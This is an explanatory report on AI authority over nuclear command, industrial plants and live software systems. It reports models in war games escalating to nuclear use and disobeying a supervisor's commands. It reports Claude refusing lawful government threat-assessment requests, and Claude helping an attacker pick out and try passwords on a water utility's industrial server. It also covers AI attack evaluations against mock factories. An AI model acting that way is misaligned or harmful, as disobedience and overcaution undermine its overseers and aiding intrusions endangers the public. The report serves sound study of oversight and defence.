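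Petrov contributed knowledge the system lacked about what a real attack would look like and how far to trust the equipment. He also admitted that he had not been sure. His superiors might have disbelieved the warning anyway, so it overstates his role to say that he alone prevented a war. But a government could automate Petrov's post and still truthfully say that a human decides whether to use nuclear weapons. That change would at least be open to question under the American wording about "informing" decisions, but not under the wording agreed in Lima.

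The Soviet Union deliberately automated part of its nuclear launch chain. Perimeter, which entered service in 1985 and which Western writers call the Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if a surprise attack had killed the leadership. As former Soviet officers have described it, leaders first had to activate the system in a crisis. It then checked its sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and tested whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, the power to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the surviving missiles and broadcast launch orders to them. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service.

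Perimeter followed fixed rules and was not AI in today's sense. By most accounts it left the last step to people, so it is compatible with a promise of human control. But the machine determined when launch authority passed, and to whom. In terms of the authority argument, a government had put a machine in charge of something vital. The two failsafes were the leaders, who had to activate it, and the officers in the bunker.

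Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command, argued that Perimeter made the world safer. A leader who is sure that his forces can retaliate after an attack does not have to fire on a warning and can wait to see whether it is false. Automation can therefore give people more time as well as less. But Perimeter reassured mainly Soviet leaders, because Moscow kept it secret and its enemies could not take it into account.

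### Language models in crisis games

Unlike Perimeter, a language model can give advice, and the nearest thing to evidence about that advice comes from games in which models play national leaders. In the best-known early experiment, in 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, run invented countries that could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose extreme violence or a nuclear strike. These models are now several generations old.

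The same paper reports that models in simulations disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. This suggests that instructing a model not to launch is a weaker safeguard than denying it access to the launch system.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the cold war rivals. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from about 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it meant to do, and the announcement did not have to be true.

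At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident built into the game made its move more extreme. It had already chosen a large nuclear campaign in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding ground, even when losing.

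In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every match against another model. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won three-quarters of those games. Payne says he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have concluded that it was a restrained player, which is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's reliance on trials in less critical decisions.

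Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The game's scoring also rewards escalation. On each turn, the side that acts more forcefully gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a side that gains enough territory wins, whereas a real leader who escalated would risk losing cities. The 95 per cent figure is therefore probably better evidence of how the models play this game than of what they would advise a president.

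A second study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, supports that suspicion. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in written scenarios, with no opponent and no score. They asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Both studies tested GPT-5.2.

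A rate per answer does look lower than a rate per game, because a game offers many chances. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a player had a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, independently of the others, its chance of doing so at some point would be:

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28 per cent

In Payne's games, the rate of tactical nuclear use ranged from 64 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 86 per cent for Claude. The number of turns explains some of the gap between the studies, and the design of the game very likely explains much of the rest.

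Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, against 10 per cent for the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which Jensen and colleagues cite, reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English, a difference that is harder to defend.

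Human advisers are inconsistent too, and Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison. In an earlier exercise simulating a crisis between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. But neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues observed a leader receiving the advice, so the experiments don't measure how often a leader would still accept a bad recommendation after meeting with people who know better. They do show that a leader who asks a model once gets one of several answers it might have given, and cannot see the others.

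### When the supplier and the customer disagree

AI is closer to the decision to attack in conventional war than in nuclear war. SIPRI notes that the United States speaks of "human control" over nuclear weapons but only of "human judgement" over the use of force with conventional ones. The second phrase is looser because a commander can exercise judgement when releasing a weapon that then finds its own target.

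Conventional targeting seems less likely to cause global harm by itself. In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke considered whether swarms of autonomous weapons could kill at least a million people across several regions. They thought this unlikely to happen soon, because production limits and costs made swarms a poor substitute for existing weapons of mass destruction. They saw a much greater danger in combining AI with nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also warns that autonomous weapons on the battlefield might attack sites connected with an enemy's nuclear forces and provoke a nuclear reply.

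However, conventional war has produced the most open dispute so far about who decides what an AI may do. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began supplying the US Defense Department in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to the company's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

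Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, while the department argued that it could not rely on a model whose maker had built limits into it. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the conservative outlet PJ Media, reports that the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. A commander who is refused a lawful threat assessment has a real complaint, whatever he thinks about autonomous weapons.

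The dispute became public in February 2026. On 4 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued two notices under different laws declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged both. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one of them and found that the department had violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

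The law in Lin's case defines a supply chain risk mainly in terms of hostile or malicious conduct, while the law in the appeals court case covers anyone who might disrupt or manipulate the technology, so Anthropic's motives did not matter there. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work that the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

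Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later the court had still not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected it to agree to a rehearing. In the meantime, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but other parts of the federal government can still use it.

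So neither side can impose its terms on the other. Anthropic can refuse to supply Claude for autonomous weapons, and the ruling does not order it to change the model, but the department can refuse to buy on those terms and look for a supplier with fewer conditions. Anthropic's refusal therefore limits only what Claude may do in the American armed forces. What other AI may do there depends on the least restrictive capable supplier, the department's own rules and Congress. A Senate bill, summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, would forbid the department to use AI to launch a nuclear weapon, to monitor people in the United States without an individual legal basis, or to kill with autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement. If it passed, it would bind the department whichever company supplied the model.

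The authority argument is about what "people" will choose to hand over. But here the system's builders and the people who wanted to use it chose differently, and the cautious builders could not decide for both groups.

### A few minutes and a summary

Nearly everyone in these disputes agrees that a person should make the gravest decisions, but a rule requiring this does little if the person can only agree. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes how that might happen. Fighting with AI leaves less time for judgement, and a commander under pressure chooses from a menu of options generated by an algorithm. The commander may also have *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement.

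Automation bias is well established in the laboratory. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to report an event, those who relied on it missed about four in ten, while those without an aid missed hardly any. Many also followed the aid's wrong instructions when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. However, the participants were students rather than military officers, and people vary in how they respond to automation. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust its help, people who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests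 that training can reduce the problem, but a short introductory course might make it worse.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had wrongly classified the plane as an enemy missile, and a human approved firing on it. A British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and had trained to react quickly and trust the system. Ten days later, a Patriot killed an American navy pilot.

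But people also make fatal mistakes when the machine is right. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the plane was climbing. Members of the crew, who believed they were under attack, reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain gave the order to fire. A system that had pointed out the contradiction might have saved the airliner.

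There is a good case for using AI to assess warnings of nuclear attack. A better program might have recognised the sunlight that triggered the Soviet false alarm in 1983. An AI would not panic, and it could compare a warning with every other sensor in seconds, or list the evidence against the conclusion that everyone in the room is about to reach. However, no country has suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have no real example of one and must train and test warning systems on simulations.

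Greater accuracy also helps less than one might expect, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, that the system never misses one, and that it gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is:

(1 ÷ 1,000,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 1,000,000 + 1 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 9 per cent

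About ten in eleven attack warnings from an extremely reliable system would then be false. If AI cut the false alarms to a tenth, the chance that an alarm was real would rise to 50 per cent, which would be a great improvement but still a terrible basis for a nuclear war. An attack is more likely in a crisis, so the same alarm is more likely to be real, and somebody has to judge how much more likely, as Petrov did. Officers with a better system will probably find this judgement harder, because they will have seen fewer false alarms and will have less reason to doubt the next one.

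A person in the loop can be a real safeguard or a formality. To be a safeguard, he needs evidence from a source other than the machine he is checking, as Petrov had from the ground radars. He also needs enough time to examine that evidence and assurance that his superiors will accept a refusal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review, audit logs and human-factors testing for systems close to nuclear weapons. Audit logs would be of little use after a nuclear war. Testing is probably the most valuable of the three beforehand, since a military can send its officers false warnings in exercises and count how many they catch.

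Having enough time to decide is the hardest condition to meet, and better AI cannot do much about it because a missile's flight time sets the limit. Governments could do more by not planning to fire on a warning. A country whose submarines would survive an attack can wait until it knows that warheads have landed, so its leader does not have to decide in ten minutes whether to believe a computer.

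## Power, water and factory controls: what AI may run and what it can break into

Governments have promised to keep AI away from the order to launch nuclear weapons, but the owners of power stations, waterworks and factories have made no similar promise about their machinery, and some already let AI adjust it while it runs.

*Operational technology* (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and run physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology (IT) in an office. In a typical plant, sensors measure pressures and temperatures. Small rugged computers called *programmable logic controllers* read the sensors and move the valves, pumps and motors. Operators watch the process on screens in a control room and send commands to the controllers. An AI could control this equipment because the plant's owner connected the AI to it, or because somebody used the AI to break in. The authority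 argument covers only the first route.

### How Google handed over its cooling

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a program that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Managers decided whether to apply each recommendation, and the cooling systems used around 40 per cent less energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). In August 2018 Google announced that the program now ran the cooling at several data centres by itself.

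*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how an AI controlled cooling in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It picked the combination that would use the least energy within a set of safety limits and sent it to the data centre, where the local control system checked it and carried it out. Google built eight safety mechanisms around the program.

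1. The AI estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence.
2. Two checks covered every action it chose, one against a list of limits that the operators had written and one by the local control system against limits of its own.
3. Continuous monitoring looked for any breach of the safety limits.
4. If the AI breached them, the system switched automatically to a neutral state.
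5. The switch was gradual, so that the equipment did not change abruptly.
6. The AI in the cloud and the equipment on site stayed in constant communication.
7. Ordinary rule-based automation stood ready to take over.
8. Operators could override the AI at any time.

The confidence estimate is part of the AI, so it would not stop an action that the AI was confidently wrong about. The check at the data centre is much stronger, because it has its own limits and would work even if every instruction from the cloud were wrong. But it can catch only actions that break a limit. If a faulty sensor reported that a hot room was cool, an instruction to slow the fans might pass the check.

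According to Gamble and Gao, the idea of direct control came from the operators. They had learned useful practices from the AI's recommendations, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same pressure when they object to having humans approve every action. Direct control improved efficiency by 12 per cent at first and by about 30 per cent after nine months. That is less than the earlier system's 40 per cent, though the two figures may have different baselines. Google had confined the AI to a narrower range of settings for safety, and planned to widen it as the technology matured.

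This history mostly supports step 4 of the authority argument, which predicts that people will not hand over control without testing and failsafes. Google tried the program for two years with people applying its advice, then gave it one job and kept several ways to take that job back. But the AI's authority grew because people were tired of a chore, without anyone having to make one large decision to put it in charge, and Google expected to keep extending that authority. The stakes were also modest, since servers that overheat shut themselves down.

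### What owners permit now

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is a more recent guide to practice than Google's announcement, which is now eight years old. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from six other countries. The guide sorts uses of AI by how close they come to the physical process.

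| Part of the plant | Typical uses of AI |
|---|---|
| Controllers beside the machines | Small, pre-trained models spot anomalies, balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. |
| Control room | Predictive models look for early signs of faults and alert the operators. |
| Whole site | Models predict when equipment will need maintenance and recommend actions to operators. |
| Business offices | Language models and agents improve workflows, often using data exported from the plant. |

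The AI closest to the machinery is usually a small program that has learned one task, while the language models that people worry about are mostly used in the offices. Power companies use these small programs to forecast demand and wind farm output, and water companies use them to find leaks and schedule pumps. A few control equipment directly. At a Japanese chemical plant in 2022, a learning program controlled the valves of a distillation column for 35 days, a job that operators had done by hand, and the owner then adopted it for regular use.

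Plant owners don't always choose deliberately to install AI. CISA notes that manufacturers now build AI into some industrial devices, and that some of these need an internet connection to function. A company could therefore add AI to its plant, and give attackers a new way in, by replacing an old part.

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026), from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, describes an AI agent with the more drastic power to restart parts of a small industrial network. The agent was trained to defend a software replica of such a network, with three control-room computers, two controllers and two water tanks. It can do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. It cannot see the intruder, so it estimates how far an attack has gone using only six counts of the data packets moving between parts of the network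 in each interval.

The estimate follows the ordinary rule for updating probabilities. Suppose that the agent gives a 10 per cent chance that somebody is tampering with a tank, and then sees packet counts that are nine times as common during tampering as in normal running. The odds become:

(10 ÷ 90) × 9 = 1, which means a 50 per cent chance of tampering

The agent then weighs the cost of acting against the cost of waiting. Le and Stadler set the cost of a tampered tank at 10 for every interval it lasts. If a restart cost 2, say, an agent that looked only one interval ahead would restart the tank whenever the chance of tampering exceeded:

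2 ÷ 10 = 20 per cent

At exactly that threshold, four out of five restarts would interrupt a tank that was running normally. That may be acceptable for a water tank, but in a furnace or a chemical reactor an abrupt restart can itself be dangerous. Le and Stadler say their work does not yet consider operational safety.

Their best agent did almost as well as one that could see everything on the network. It had some help, however. As Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out, it relied on a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real defender would seldom have. The researchers collected 40,000 intervals of 30 seconds each, about two weeks of traffic, but a full model of the traffic would have taken roughly 100 million:

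100,000,000 × 30 seconds ≈ 95 years

The researchers settled for a simpler model and did not test whether their agent would work on a different network. The agent is therefore far from ready for use at a real waterworks, though they plan to try it on industrial equipment with a partner.

### How industrial failsafes work, and when they fail

Industry had failsafes long before it had AI, and most of them work regardless of what gave a bad command. An *interlock* prevents an action unless some condition holds. For example, a pump will not start while its outlet valve is shut, just as a microwave oven will not run with its door open. An interlock in the wiring works even if the controller has gone wrong. One in software is cheaper and easier to change, but anyone who can reprogram the controller can remove it. Neither kind helps against a danger the designer did not foresee, and maintenance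 staff sometimes bypass an interlock to finish a job and forget to restore it.

Dangerous plants also have a *safety system* separate from the ordinary controls. It has its own sensors, its own logic and its own valves, and its only task is to bring the plant to a safe state when some measure goes too far. Suppose that the ordinary controls of a boiler let the pressure rise dangerously once in ten years, that the safety system fails to respond one time in 100, and that a mechanical relief valve also fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the boiler will burst at a rate of:

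0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year, or once in 100,000 years

Multiplying the failure probabilities of safety layers is valid only if the failures are independent. Poor maintenance can disable two layers together. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank stuck, and the separate switch that should have stopped the filling didn't work either. The tank overflowed and exploded. An attacker is more dangerous than an accidental failure because he can look for the second layer after defeating the first. In 2017, hackers got into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware now known as Triton. The system detected a fault and shut the plant down as designed, which led to the discovery of the intrusion, but the hackers had already reached equipment that was supposed to be out of reach.

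*Manual override* works only if operators know that something is wrong. The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. According to Booz Allen's *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack*, it entered an isolated network on a USB drive in 2010 and fed the operators false sensor data while it destroyed equipment through the controllers. Operators who see normal readings have no reason to use the override. Manual control has worked well in other attacks. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within hours.

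CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may also lose the skills to run equipment when the AI fails. Aviation has already had this problem. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that height, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died. As an automatic system improves, people get less practice and are left with harder cases. CISA and its partners recommend that operators keep practising and learn to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings or their own senses.

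The remaining failsafe is *fallback to simple control*, like the ordinary rules that stood behind Google's AI. The simple system may not be able to run the plant if the owner has stopped maintaining it, or has used the AI to run the plant closer to its limits than the old rules could manage. A fallback also needs a trigger, and an AI whose performance declines slowly may never cross the threshold that sets it off.

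### What the rules require

CISA and its partners advise owners to limit AI's active control of industrial equipment unless a human is in the loop. They say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can invent plausible but false information. They also recommend that any process using AI be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual control, and that owners ask manufacturers for a way to turn AI features off. They prefer that plants send data out to the AI without giving it a standing connection into the plant, which restricts the AI's access as well as its authority.

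This advice is sensible and, as the document states, entirely voluntary. Several companies that sell industrial security contributed to it, as did the oil company BP, but most of the recommended measures would require an owner to spend engineering time rather than buy a new product.

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this binding. It treats an AI as *high-risk* if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers of such a system must manage its risks and keep logs. They must also design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties from August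 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Even then, the duties may cover less than they seem to. The Act's explanatory recitals describe a safety component as something that directly protects infrastructure or people but is not necessary for the system to function, such as a water pressure monitor. An AI that only chooses the cheapest pumping schedule might not qualify. The recitals also exclude components used solely for cybersecurity, so a commercial version of the KTH agent could be exempt from the high-risk duties even though it had the power to restart a live process.

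### Breaking into a mock factory

None of these rules binds somebody who breaks in. In October 2026 the American consulting firm Booz Allen reported that leading AI models met all eight of its objectives when they attacked a mock factory in an isolated laboratory in Virginia. The factory had hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* says that the firm told the models the boundaries of the networks but gave them no code or engineering documents. In the last test a model took control of the arm and moved it. In one run a model went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Townsend's *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026) reports the same time.

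The experiment required a person to approve any physical action, a rule that a real attacker would leave out. The factory's own defences were less effective at stopping the models. Firewalls, barriers between networks and security software slowed them or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first refused a stop command, and an equipment setting blocked a remote motor start in one run. But the models often found another way. At one point a single gateway gave a model a route to fourteen devices, including every controller it had identified. The model recognised that it could send them commands while showing the operators false readings, much as Stuxnet had done.

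A skilled engineer could have done most of what the models did. The models relied heavily on default passwords and the devices' normal means of communication. But one run combined work that used to take several specialists and days of effort.

Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises the firm's security services and the same Virginia laboratory, so the firm stands to gain from alarming results. The firm also designed the factory and the objectives. The fastest run is the least typical one. When the models meet all eight objectives, the test doesn't show at what point they would fail or how a better-defended factory would have done.

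Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has a test called "Cooling Tower" that simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The most recent completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none got past the third. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model also failed to complete the attack. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 failed in the same way.

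By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Still, the best result had risen from three steps to all seven in about three months. The test is easier than a real attack because the models start with access to the network, nobody defends it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it cannot tell whether such a model could attack a well-defended system.

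A third set of tests measured whether models could plan attacks, not whether they could carry them out. The security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems using information it supplied. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced a workable plan in about 90 per cent of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered to be at the frontier succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 per cent, and the best model that anyone can download succeeded in 36.2 per cent. If downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only months, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, they will soon exceed that figure.

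Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the models in the Frenos study sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, which makes a plan much less useful than it looks. It also reports that Frenos said it had not shown that AI could choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check why some frontier models did three to five times as well as others.

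### The water utility in Monterrey

The best evidence from outside a laboratory comes from Mexico, where an unknown attacker broke into several government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Researchers at Gambit Security later recovered a large collection of the attacker's material. Dragos, an industrial security company, examined more than 350 items concerning the water and drainage utility for greater Monterrey and described them in *AI in the Breach*.

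The attacker had got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to gather information there. Claude found a server that connected the offices to the industrial systems, recognised what it was and judged it a valuable target. Nobody had asked it to look for industrial equipment, and the attacker had shown little knowledge of the subject. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from the body through which American water companies share warnings, makes the same point. Claude then tried many passwords on the server, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever reached the controls.

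The utility had not put an AI in charge of anything. The attacker gave Claude the authority to act, and Claude itself picked out the industrial equipment as a target and supplied much of the skill. Any refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude did not prevent the attempt. The login page required only a single password, and the attempt failed because that password happened not to be on Claude's lists. The same attempt might succeed at a utility that had kept the manufacturer's default password. We can't tell what would have happened after a successful login. A safety system might have blocked dangerous commands, or the attacker might not have wanted to send any.

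Dragos concluded that current models give attackers no new industrial techniques, and it has not seen autonomous AI disrupt infrastructure in the field. Because Dragos sells industrial security, its modest view of the danger is more persuasive than an alarming one would have been. Dragos also says that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough and that companies also need the kind of monitoring it sells. That claim serves its business, but it may be correct, because a password can keep an attacker out without alerting anyone to the attempt.

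### Which defences worked

In both the tests and the Mexican case, most of what slowed the attackers was old, ordinary defences. These included a password that Claude could not guess in Mexico, and barriers between networks and settings on individual machines at Booz Allen. SANS, which trains security staff, draws a similar lesson from Dragos' work on real intrusions in 2025. Where a company had divided its network properly, attacks were "slower, louder, and easier to manage", and this mattered more than the tools or the number of staff. Frenos also recommends separating networks and setting tighter limits on remote access.

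Slowing an attacker helps only if somebody uses the extra time to respond. If an intrusion takes a week, a person has time to notice it, find out what it is and disconnect the plant, but 16 minutes is too short for that, especially at a small utility with nobody on duty at night. This gives owners a strong reason to let a defensive AI act without asking, as the KTH agent does. Because attackers are using AI, even owners who would prefer to keep AI away from their machinery may feel compelled to let a defensive agent shut it down. The plant's safety then depends partly on the safeguards around that agent, because a false alarm could also stop the water.

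AI can also help defenders without any authority over live equipment. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used a tool called ALOHA to reconstruct an attack of more than 100 steps on a simulated water treatment plant. PNNL (2026) says that defending against it took three hours, whereas rebuilding such an attack would typically have taken weeks. A utility that learns its weaknesses this way can fix them at its own pace. But many utilities are short of money and staff, and testing can disrupt service, so those that most need such tools may be slow to use them.

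### Attacks without AI

Attackers have done more physical damage by other means. Help Net Security reports that within six months attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing floods and loss of pressure, and shut down a gas-turbine plant in Britain for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI. Yeni Şafak reports that hackers tampered with supermarket refrigerators in France to spoil food and start fires.

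Attackers can disrupt power generation without using computers. In late summer 2026, saboteurs in Germany fired conductive projectiles at high-voltage lines beside a substation in Brandenburg and shut down one generating unit. Hours later, an attack on a substation near Cologne cut off five units with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts, according to Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026). The wider electricity supply remained stable. European grid operators keep automatic reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, so if all five units went offline at once, the grid withstood a larger loss than those reserves were meant to cover.

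These cases can support opposite conclusions. If people can already flood a town or shut down a power station without AI, then AI has not created the danger, and the damage so far has been local. But the attacks also show that many plants are easy to disrupt. They have been protected until now partly because few people have both the skill and the wish to attack them, and AI makes the skill more common.

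### From a local outage to global harm

None of these cases came close to global harm. To cause it, a local attack would have to grow in several ways at once, starting with the number of sites it reaches. Every plant has its own layout, age and mixture of equipment, so a method that works at one waterworks may fail at the next. But thousands of sites in different countries may use the same model of controller or the same remote-access software, and a flaw in it exposes all of them. The NotPetya malware of 2017 spread this way through office computers. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and within hours it had crippled companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk. It caused billions of dollars in damage but did not set civilisation back.

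An attacker would also have to keep the systems down. On 28 April 2025, nearly 60 million people lost electricity when almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal blacked out within seconds. Investigators found a chain of excessive voltages and no cyberattack. As the voltage rose, protective devices disconnected generators. This helped spread the blackout, but it also kept the machines intact, and operators had restored nearly all the power by the next morning. To cause a lasting blackout, an attacker would have to wreck equipment rather than switch it off. Large transformers are the obvious worry, because a replacement can take years to arrive. Wrecking them would generally require defeating the protective devices as well as the controls, and some of those devices are mechanical.

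A long blackout would disrupt other services. Pumps, telephones and petrol stations need electricity, and power stations need water, communications and fuel. A region can normally get help from its neighbours, as Spain did from France and Morocco. If many regions lost power at the same time, fewer neighbours would have power, crews or spare parts to lend, so the damage might grow faster than the number of plants attacked.

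This is where AI could make the most difference. Suppose that a team of human experts needs two weeks to prepare an attack on one plant. For ten such teams to prepare 500 plants would take:

500 × 2 ÷ 10 = 100 weeks

Copies of an AI agent could work on all 500 together, if the attacker could pay for the computing. The attacker could also gain access gradually and then use it all at once. Booz Allen says that intruders often stay in industrial networks for months or years before anyone detects them, and American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. But each intrusion gives defenders another chance to notice, and one discovery may expose a method that the others share. The attacks would also have to get past safety systems at plants that the AI had never seen, and no published test has shown a model doing that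 at even one real plant.

The owners of those plants can at least shorten an outage by keeping spare parts, leaving some protective devices off the network, and employing enough people who still know how to run the pumps by hand.

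## Software agents with permission to change live systems

Many companies now let AI agents write, install and repair software while customers are using it. They have less reason to keep an agent away from a website's code than the owner of a waterworks has to keep one away from the pumps. Programmers call the system that customers use *live*, or *in production*, to distinguish it from test copies. Agents have already broken several live systems. The damage has been small, but the cases show how people hand over control in practice. According to step 4 of the authority argument, people will not hand over control without testing and failsafes.

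### How an agent gets its permissions

At an ordinary company, an AI agent can get permission to change live systems without anyone formally putting it in charge. A programmer installs an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code on a work laptop, and several small decisions then determine what it may do.

1. **Credentials.** The agent usually runs under the programmer's own account, so it can use the passwords and keys stored there. Many of these are *tokens*, long strings of characters that a program sends in place of a password. A service that receives a valid token carries out the request, whether a person or an agent sent it.
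2. **Tool connections.** The programmer links the agent to other services, such as the company's database or the cloud provider that rents it computers.
3. **Approval prompts.** Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked every user before it ran a command or changed a file, and it still does so for large business customers. The user can approve a single action or tell it not to ask again about actions of that kind.
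4. **The setting that turns the prompts off.** One option, which Anthropic named "dangerously-skip-permissions", lets the agent do everything without asking.

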